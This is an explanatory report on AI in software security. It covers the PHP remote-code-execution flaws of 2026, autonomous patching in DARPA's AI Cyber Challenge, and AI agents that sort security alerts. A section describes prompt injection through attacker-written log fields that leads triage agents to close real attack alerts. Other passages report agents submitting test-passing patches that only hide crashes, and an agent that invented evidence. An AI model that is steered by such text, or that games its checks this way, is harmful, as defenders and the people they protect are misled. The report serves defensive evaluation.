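By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both. In the first, if a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request could use.

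A PHP developer had found the first signs of the memory-limit problem two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing another issue from an outside audit. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback: one might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another might force changes on many independent add-ons. The team decided by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had shown a working attack, and the few developers who understood that part of the code had other duties, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

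The stalemate ended when researchers produced working attacks. Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP for Patch the Planet on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to exploit the memory problem. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on 24 August. From 11 August, fixing the problem was the top priority for all the Foundation's security staff.

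AI deserves a good deal of the credit for this discovery, though how much is disputed. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz used the same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own Wiz Atlas. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious. It had used only generally available models with no special tools, and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The case is therefore evidence about experts working with a strong model, not a test of Codex Security running by itself.

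People wrote the fixes, and Volker Dusch, who works on AI security at the Foundation, credited three of its full-time developers in his interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The faulty pattern could appear in many places in PHP's code, and missing one would mean another release. The security team's rules require a person to write or review each patch, so an AI could have drafted one, but Dusch described developers spending days and nights in the code.

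OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on the day of the PHP release, says that OpenAI "led a coalition" of maintainers, researchers and security companies, and that the maintainers led the fixes and the release. Most people don't install PHP from the project itself, so Linux distributors had to package the fix, hosting companies had to prepare, and firms such as Cloudflare wrote filters to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. OpenAI and its partners also brought in the White House and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

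The maintainers could not keep to the release date they had chosen. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that word of the flaws began spreading on social media and that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. PHP moved the release forward by a day, but no earlier, because distributors were still packaging the fix. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the fix early, published it more than six hours before the agreed time. Anyone could then use the fix to work out the flaw while most users still had no patch.

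At least one attacker may not have needed the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release. Defenders had found the flaws two months before that attempt but had not finished repairing them.

Having people write the patches did not guarantee a complete repair either. Two days after the release, PHP warned of a related flaw. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it required an unlikely combination of settings, so the maintainers left the fix for a routine release and told users which setting to turn off. The bigger problem came in November, when PHP patched seven more critical flaws. One came from an incomplete fix for the October pair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), which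 was the danger Dusch had described.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes a standard process that OpenAI has since proposed for such cases. In the first of the five stages, the people fixing a flaw also have advanced models attack the patch and look for related flaws. This seems a good use for the models, because they can search for places a developer missed without authority to change anything, and a false alarm takes only the time needed to check it. The maintainers would still decide who hears about a flaw before the public does.

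### Whether human review is the bottleneck

Calif took 12 days to find a working attack on PHP, and the maintainers and their partners took another 71 to release a fix. OpenAI argued in June that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could repair them. That is broadly right, but human review is only part of the delay in patching, and agents can help with some parts more than others.

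The strain is easiest to measure in the checking of reports. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 CVEs that the team published between 1 July and mid-October, and 106 reports that it closed because they were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or did not reproduce. The team closed about seven reports for every flaw it published, and still had a backlog. AI has made reports much easier to write but not to check. The team takes as long to rule out a crash that does not reproduce as it does to confirm a real flaw.

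The people who run the agents can take on some of this work. PHP accepts reports written with AI if the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it. In the Patch the Planet project, Trail of Bits engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the project in June, stresses that this step is valuable because even the best models produce many false positives. The engineers also built a system that searches a project for variants of old flaws and uses AI judges to remove duplicates and weak findings before a person reviews the rest. This saves maintainers work, but someone still has to check the findings. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the first push, which it could hardly do for every project.

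AI can also help maintainers. PHP's team uses Daybreak Red to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause. A person still decides each case and its severity. But if a model wrongly groups two different flaws, a busy reviewer may never look closely at the second.

Choosing a fix is harder to speed up. In 2024 PHP's team had several candidate fixes and could not settle on one. A patching agent would have added another. The team lacked proof that the flaw was dangerous, a way to decide between imperfect options, and enough people free to do the work. An AI-assisted audit supplied the proof. For a project in this position, an agent's ability to demonstrate an attack may be more useful than its ability to write a patch. The team has since begun moving from consensus to majority decisions, and the Foundation has hired more people, neither of which depends on a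 better model.

Organisations with more staff can move much faster. OpenAI reported five flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, and says three were found and fixed within days of entering the code. Two days before a hacking contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found, and five of the six teams planning to attack Firefox withdrew. People presumably reviewed those patches too, so human approval need not take months. Delays arise when many reports reach a few people who also have other work.

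A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security research group, Talos, that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. An analysis by VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP that the project no longer updates. Authorities including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline, and companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites. Letting agents write patches without human review would do little to protect servers that nobody maintains.

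As a more drastic remedy, OpenAI asks whether governments or operators should be able to exploit a flaw to get into and patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. It also describes a future in which scanners continuously search the whole internet and either alert a site's owner or repair the system themselves.

The second option would remove the approval step that Codex Security keeps. A maintainer who accepts a patch judges whether it is right for the software in general, but only the operator knows what else a particular server does and when it can safely restart. Automatically patching a neglected blog is likely to do more good than harm. But if the blog's server also shows a water company's staff the level in a reservoir, an unexpected restart could leave them without a reading when they need one.

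## Automatic patching in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven AI systems had about six days to find and patch flaws in real software with no person involved. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its health counterpart. The systems submitted patches themselves, whereas commercial agents such as Codex Security leave that step to a person. People reviewed the contest patches only after the round had ended. Together the systems patched 43 of 63 planted flaws, but some submitted patches were wrong even though they passed every automatic test.

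### Rules and scoring

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The final's scored round opened on 26 June 2025, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, explained that the rules prohibited human interaction. After deploying its system, a team could not repair anything that broke.

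The fullest account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). They include members of three finalist teams and of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, so they have a stake in the contest, but they had access to the complete contest database.

The 48 scored tasks used 24 open-source projects, which the organisers chose for their importance to critical infrastructure and healthcare. The projects included curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic and has 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted 40 flaws in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training. In 16 tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws that a particular change to the code had introduced or exposed. Each team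 could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the software crash. Each scored task came with harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software, and a flaw counted only if an input could reach it through a harness. Requiring a crash made judging practical but excluded the many kinds of flaw that do not normally cause one, such as a web page showing one customer another customer's bill.

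A patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass functional tests, which check that the software still does its job. The organisers could add their own tests, and systems could not always run the tests themselves. A patch also had to stop every crashing input that any team had found for the same flaw. As Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains, this rewarded patches that fixed the cause over patches that filtered out one input. After the round, the organisers checked the patches by hand.

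| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A correct patch | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a scanner's report of a flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Except for bundles, a submission earned full points if it arrived at once and half if it arrived just before the deadline. The organisers then added up the points for each task and multiplied the total by a factor based on accuracy:

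Task score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles)

A system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost none of its score, one that was right half the time lost 6 per cent, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. The penalty for guessing was therefore small compared with the harm a wrong patch could do to a live service.

### Flaws found, patches accepted and money spent

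The seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 43, or 68 per cent of the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those they found. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

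These totals combine the results of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, reports that its system found 33 of the 63 planted flaws and correctly patched 27 of them, so an organisation running that system alone would have fixed fewer than half.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of them, with patches for 11. DARPA's programme manager, Carney, reported in the award-ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, that all 11 patches were for Java code and that three were for flaws the system had not managed to trigger. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which had been patched.

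Team Atlanta, which combined researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, won $1.5 million. The table leaves out duplicate patches.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Patches counted | Patches accepted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 37 | 31 | $103,300 |
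| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 24 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 63 | 20 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 4 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 |

The organisers accepted 99 of the 202 patches. Theori and Fuzzing Brain account for 89 of the 103 rejections, mostly in bursts on one or two tasks, so the overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to how a typical system performed. Theori still came third, and would have come second without the accuracy penalty.

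DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison is too favorable to the systems, because Carney's slides show that $152 is the cost of any one success, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $3,600 per accepted patch, including the cost of finding the flaws. These figures exclude the cost of two years of development.

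### From crash to patch in the winning system

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Team Atlanta's whole system, and *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that writes patches. One of the flaws the patch-writing part fixed was in shadowsocks-libev, an encrypted proxy. When the program reads the letter "t" in a settings file, it expects the word "true" and checks that enough characters remain. The check was off by one, so a file that ended too early could make the program read past the end of its data.

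The system looked for such flaws mainly by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. Language models wrote scripts that produced inputs in a format the software would accept. The system could use roughly 1,500 processor cores on a 12-hour task and 3,000 on a six-hour one.

When an input caused a crash, a managing program ran it again in a copy of the organisers' environment. It then compared the list of functions running at the time of the crash with those from earlier crashes, and discarded duplicates. This comparison misses some duplicates, so the patching part also tested the input against the patches it had already written. If an old patch stopped the crash, the flaw was probably the same one.

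Each new crash went to four machines, each of which ran several patching agents in turn. The team used models from several suppliers so that one company's usage limits could not stall all four machines. A typical agent read the crash report, looked up the relevant code and wrote a patch. It then compiled the software, reran the crashing input and the project's tests, and used any failure to improve its next attempt. One agent could test its work up to ten times.

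The system took the first patch that passed. The team had considered having a model compare the candidates, but one stalled machine could then have delayed the rest, and late patches earned fewer points. Some agents quickly produced patches that just deleted the faulty function, so the team ran the most accurate agents first. In a later test, the first-choice agent produced 91 per cent of the successful patches.

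Before submitting a patch, the system compiled it and reran the crashing input. It also confirmed that the patch changed only source code, not the harnesses, and that no other patch had fixed the flaw in the meantime. The shadowsocks patch corrected the check for "true" and made the same correction for "false" and "null", where the system had not detected a flaw.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

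Researchers call a patch "plausible" if the patched software compiles, no longer crashes on the known input and passes its tests. A plausible patch can still leave the flaw in place or break something the tests don't cover.

Team Atlanta's system submitted a patch for a Java program that used a library to turn stored text into data. Some text made the library crash. The patch caught the error and returned an empty result, which stopped the crash but left the flaw in how the library read the text. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch that caused a different kind of harm. To stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder, the patch only needed to check where the archive's links pointed. Instead, it rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which would stop working if someone moved the folder.

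How often this happens depends heavily on the tests. In *PatchIsland*, Kim and colleagues reviewed their system's 42 submissions and found that one of the 28 patches for planted flaws was wrong, as were ten of the 14 for unplanned flaws. They blame the higher error rate on a lack of functional tests for the unplanned flaws. Fourteen is a small sample, but a company patching its own code usually has no tests written with the particular flaw in mind either.

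Zhang and colleagues also tested two single agents on the 63 planted flaws, giving each agent the crashing input and the crash report. Two experts then read the patches that had passed the automatic checks and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (38 per cent), as well as 26 of 57 (46 per cent) from one of Team Atlanta's agents working alone. The more accurate contest systems had 16 to 21 per cent of their patches judged wrong. They typically tested each patch against many crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched software or had a model criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had no patches rejected, though it submitted only 11.

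Newer models make fewer such mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the Claude Code test with agents from early 2026. The best agents patched about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33, and about 80 per cent of their passing patches were correct, up from 62 per cent. However, each setup ran only once, because people had to check the results. In the original test, Claude Code's patches cost $120 to generate and took a person-week to review. Models have improved again since the 2026 test.

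### Six days without an operator

The final tested whether a system could work for days without help, and several could not. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until about the time they received a Wireshark task that needed around a terabyte of disk space, and then almost stopped scoring, probably because their disks filled up. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

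Team Atlanta's winning system also had failures. A broken link among one project's files kept its patching component from starting, so three flaws went unpatched. On every task based on one Java library, the system kept signaling that it was running but did no visible work. Such a silent failure would be dangerous in regular use, since a team that gets no reports from its security agent may conclude that there is nothing to find. A line of code meant to keep the system from patching harnesses would have disabled most of its patching, but the team found the mistake hours before the deadline.

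The contest tested reliability more than skill on hard problems. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the planted flaws, about half of the total, and Claude Code could patch 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably used only standard techniques like these would have finished in the top three.

Under the contest's rules, the organisers tried each patch on a test copy rather than a running service, so a wrong patch lost points but could not cause an outage. The results therefore don't show how often a patch would break another program that relied on the old behaviour, or what a restart would interrupt. They are good evidence for letting an agent find flaws and write patches unattended, but poor evidence for letting it install them, because even the more accurate systems got about one patch in five or six wrong.

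### The released systems

The rules required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the awards, and DARPA scheduled the rest for later that August. DARPA and ARPA-H offered the teams another $1.4 million to build the technology into software that critical infrastructure uses.

The released systems are hard for others to run. Each was built for a large cluster of cloud machines and a budget of hundreds of dollars per task, while many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers who need a cheap tool that runs on one computer. They would also need a way to pay for the language models and to fit the patches into their usual review. Zhang and colleagues point to OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project, as a start on these problems.

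Researchers have already used the contest's material. *PatchIsland* reports a rerun of three finalists' patching components on 92 planted flaws from the released data. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the contest's Java flaws to compare designs for patching agents.

At least one fix from the contest matches a change in widely used software. Team Atlanta's system found that a malformed file could send PDFBox, a Java library for handling PDFs, into an endless loop, and wrote a patch that makes the library track the parts it has already visited. PDFBox's maintainers later merged a patch that was identical apart from a blank line. Someone had proposed that patch after Team Atlanta's system wrote its own, but Kim and colleagues cannot say whether it came from their system.

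Evidence that critical infrastructure operators use the systems is harder to find. Zhang and colleagues name no power company, water utility or hospital that runs one, and they treat wider adoption as work still to be done.

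## AI agents that sort security alerts

A triage agent investigates security alerts and either closes them itself or advises an analyst which ones to close. Its mistakes can be harder to notice than a bad patch, which a reviewer can read before it takes effect. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, analysts may have no reason to look at it again, and the attack behind it can continue. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that these agents can save analysts a lot of time, but the evidence for letting them close alerts that nobody else will read is much weaker.

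### From alert to verdict

An alert usually begins when activity on a network matches a detection rule. It joins a queue in the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which a security operations center (SOC) uses to collect and search its logs. A first-tier analyst then closes it or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Most alerts come from legitimate activity that happens to match a rule, so the analyst has to know or find out what is normal on that network.

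*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts sort alerts at a large university, where two of the researchers joined the security operations center (SOC) as analysts. Suppose a rule flags a connection to a suspicious outside address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, works out which device was using that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Each lookup uses a different system, and analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one to the next.

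The researchers built an agent that does these lookups. An analyst gives it a ticket number, and it chooses each search based on the results of the last one. It then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommended action and the supporting evidence. Commercial agents work similarly but can start without an analyst. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an investigation plan, a series of refined searches and a verdict with an explanation. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes an agent that also records its evidence and, for some types of alert, takes analysts' feedback into account.

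Products differ more in what happens after the verdict. Splunk, which sells a widely used SIEM, has an agent that recommends a verdict and shows the analyst its reasons. Microsoft's phishing agent starts when an employee reports a suspicious email, and resolves the alert itself if it judges the email harmless. Microsoft has since extended the agent to identity and cloud alerts. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows customers how to build a system that closes an alert if the agent is highly confident that the alert is false, and otherwise sends it to an analyst.

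When an agent only recommends closure, the alert stays in the queue, and a wrong recommendation does no harm unless the analyst accepts it. When the agent closes the alert itself, the analyst saves the time of reading it but loses the chance to disagree. A security operations center (SOC) can reopen a closed alert, but someone first needs a reason to go back to it.

### Five missed attacks in 10,000 alerts

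Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 come from real attacks. Its agent catches 95 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Analysts now have 293 alerts to read instead of 10,000, and about a third of them are real. The agent is right about 98 per cent of the time, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time and miss all 100 attacks. Accuracy mostly reflects how the agent handles harmless alerts, because they are so common. For the same reason, 99.95 per cent of the agent's closures are correct even though it missed one real alert in 20. Microsoft estimates that in most organisations more than 90 per cent of the emails employees report are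 false alarms, so a phishing agent could be 90 per cent accurate there by dismissing every report.

The five missed attacks are also hard to find afterwards. A random recheck of 200 closed alerts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the five. One of the university's analysts estimated that closing a ticket by hand took 10 to 20 minutes. Even at ten minutes each, rereading all 9,707 alerts would take more than 1,600 hours.

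The harm from five misses depends partly on the attacks. An intrusion often sets off several alerts, so analysts may catch it through another one, but the five could also be the only traces of a single careful intruder. The misses also need to be compared with how many attacks people would miss. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data suggesting that second-tier analysts under time pressure catch 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks. In this example they would miss 10 to 15, and a team that never reaches most of its queue would miss more.

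Real attacks may be much rarer than one alert in 100. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would contain one real attack, and the same agent would escalate about 200 harmless alerts alongside it. Making the agent less likely to flag harmless activity usually makes it miss more attacks too.

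### What tests of agents show

Ndichu and colleagues conclude in their survey that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making" for security-critical work in a security operations centre (SOC). They reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found only nine that used real SOC alerts or a live deployment. Two of those nine involved generative AI. One was Microsoft's trial of its own product. In the other, researchers analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts most often asked for help with understanding commands or writing text, and generally did not leave high-stakes decisions to the model.

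The survey's search ended in April 2026, before several more detailed tests came out. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack, which produced 225 of the benchmark's 1,247 alerts. An agent starts with one alert and has to search the logs for everything else. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and even the best missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. That design still classified roughly 93 per cent of all alerts correctly, so a high accuracy figure can hide many missed attack alerts.

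The agents often treated an empty search result as a reason to dismiss an alert, although it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

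Tsegai and colleagues then built a different agent on the same model. One part investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first part's reasoning, and a third decides. The agent can close an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless explanation or its search is sufficiently complete. This version missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so the improvement from the new design is a more lasting result than the 40 per cent miss rate.

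Even the improved result is weak evidence of how well the new agent detects serious intrusions, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of web scanning. The agent missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for an attacker gaining higher privileges, but five alerts are too few to support a conclusion. It did better in a second scenario with a wider range of attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts.

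The agent in *SIR-Bench* makes the opposite trade-off, missing only 14 of 475 real incidents but wrongly escalating 85 of 319 false alarms. At those rates, the SOC in the earlier example would miss about three attacks and read about 2,600 harmless alerts. That might suit a hospital with a large security team, but a small water utility could still have the backlog of unread alerts that it bought the agent to clear.

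A SOC can also limit which alerts a model may close. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated company network. When Google's Gemini 4 could close any alert, it removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms but left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. Canale then built a complete system with better detection and a fixed policy. The policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if its stated confidence that they were harmless was at least 90 per cent.

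With this system, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and none of the 127 detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. The model was only partly responsible for keeping the attacks in the queue, since 102 of them would have reached analysts whatever its verdict. On three new simulated networks, the model's verdict mattered for 23 attacks, and it lost four of them. The policy also relies on the model's confidence ratings. Some smaller models that Canale trained gave a rating of 90 per cent for every answer, so a rule like the one in Google's playbook is useful only if someone has checked that the model makes fewer mistakes when its rating is high.

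### Analysts working with an agent

The strongest evidence on how an agent changes analysts' work comes from a vendor, Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the company's agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, while 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious listed first. The remaining 59 received the emails in that same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

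Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and the analyst reads only the rest, as in Microsoft's product. Bono attributes about 83 per cent of the gain to this shorter queue and the remainder to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The 6.5-fold figure also comes from a set of 93 emails on which the agent made no mistakes.

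Bono therefore repeated the calculation for an agent that catches 80 per cent of malicious emails and whose flags are correct 80 per cent of the time, in a queue where a fifth of the emails are malicious. The gain fell to 3.1 times, which is still large. The 80 per cent figures are close to Microsoft's internal measurements at the time. But an agent that caught 80 per cent of attacks would miss 20 of the 100 in the earlier example, instead of five.

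To test whether analysts would notice the agent's mistakes, Bono gave some emails false verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent in the control group. Analysts were more sceptical when the agent called a harmless email malicious. They were wrong 54 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

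Analysts still caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails that an agent had judged harmless, and they would have caught none if the agent had closed them. Bono therefore goes too far in concluding that showing analysts these emails has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent. A better argument for automatic closure is that analysts would otherwise have to read thousands of harmless emails to find a few malicious ones. A SOC that accepts this argument could still have analysts recheck a sample without seeing the agent's verdict. These checks would rarely catch an attack in time, but over many months they would help the SOC estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

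In the university study, six analysts used an agent on 108 tickets for live alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. The agent could search the SOC's systems but could not close a ticket or disable an account. Analysts reused at least part of its text in 91 per cent of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommended action in 69 per cent.

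Most of the analysts' changes downgraded an alert. The agent labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The agent had no tool that could provide this context. In all seven direct disagreements, the agent labeled the alert malicious and the analyst labeled it harmless.

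No analyst changed any of the agent's verdicts from harmless to malicious. The agent may have been right each time, or the analysts may have deferred to it, as Bono's analysts did. Banstola and colleagues cannot tell which, because nobody independently checked the answers. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, so the results may not apply to the whole queue.

The three most active users estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the time per ticket, but the SOC had no records of how long analysts took without it. Analysts barely used the agent in its first month. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, and over the last four weeks analysts used it on almost half of all tickets. The screenshots let analysts check the agent's claims about an address's reputation without repeating the search, because the language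 model could invent a claim but could not create a screenshot.

### Vendors' claims

Vendors tend to publish figures for time saved. Microsoft's *Security Copilot* credits the triage agent with saving St. Luke's University Health Network, an American hospital group, nearly 200 hours a month by handling thousands of false phishing alerts. It does not give the number of malicious emails the agent closed by mistake. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that a Google announcement similarly gave the number of alerts handled and the time saved but no false-positive rates.

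Dropzone AI (2025), which sells a triage agent, describes a study with 148 participants as independent, although the study tested Dropzone's own product and Dropzone released it with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using the product finished investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. The direction of the result is believable because Bono also found large gains in speed. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* says that participants investigated two alerts, both already escalated, so the study cannot show whether the product would have closed a real attack before anyone saw it.

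Google measures accuracy by comparing its agent's verdicts with those of human experts, according to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*. This measure is reliable only to the extent that the experts agree with one another. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a test in which three analysts at one company sorted the same queue. One escalated 17 per cent of the alerts, another 24 per cent and the third 62 per cent. An agent that closely matched one analyst could still disagree with the other two.

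A buyer can test an alert-sorting agent by staging harmless attacks on its own network and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes. The buyer already knows how those alerts should be handled, and they come from the systems the agent would protect.

### Text that attackers write

Prompt injection is difficult to avoid in triage because the agent's evidence includes text from attackers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) gives examples such as the web addresses an intruder requests, the usernames they try and the headers of their emails. Security systems log this text, and a triage agent reads it when investigating. A coding agent can sometimes work without reading material from strangers, but a triage agent that ignored everything attackers wrote would lose much of the evidence it needs.

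Attackers can mislead an agent with text that contains no commands. Canale found that models closed more alerts about real attacks when attacker-controlled fields contained misleading content, even though the models were instructed to treat every field as untrusted. A filter that looks only for hidden commands would miss such content. Gemini 4 was harder to mislead than a smaller Gemini model, but it could still be misled.

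Safeguards outside the model offer more dependable protection. In Canale's complete system, the riskiest alerts bypass the model, so misleading text cannot cause it to close them. A simulated attacker who kept rewriting the text also failed to hide any of the seven attacks that the model's verdict could still affect, though seven is a small sample. The system also raises alerts on the accounts and machines linked to an attack, so when the model wrongly closes one alert, another often stays open. Read-only access, as in the university's agent, limits a successful injection to producing a bad report. An agent that can isolate machines is more dangerous, because an attacker might cause it to disconnect a healthy one.

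### Over-reliance and lost skills

Analysts worry about relying too heavily on AI. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models. They attributed the tools' limitations more to their SOCs' lack of readiness and people's tendency to over-rely on the tools than to the models. In Bono's trial, analysts missed far more malicious emails after seeing a false reassurance, which supports this concern.

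Banstola and colleagues are more optimistic. The analysts they studied rewrote verdicts they disagreed with, and when one asked where a suspicious web domain had come from, it turned out that the agent had invented it. However, the agent was experimental and analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them careful. The researchers acknowledge that analysts' trust might change if management formally approved the agent. Towards the end of the study, one analyst said they didn't work tickets without it.

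The effect on skill is harder to measure. Many analysts learn the job through first-tier triage, and the university's SOC also trains students. Its managers gave the agent only to analysts with at least six months in the SOC, so that they would be more likely to notice its mistakes. Those analysts had learned by working alerts by hand. If agents take over that work, the next group may have less of the knowledge they need to supervise the agents. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), based on research inside a SOC in late 2025, concludes that text generated by these tools changes how analysts' unwritten expertise develops.

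Copying addresses between browser tabs arguably teaches an analyst very little after the first few weeks. An analyst at the university said the agent took away "boring procedural tasks" and left more time to study each ticket in depth. The extra time may well make experienced analysts better at their jobs. But the researchers did not test how well anyone worked without the agent, and four months may be too short for a decline in skill to show.

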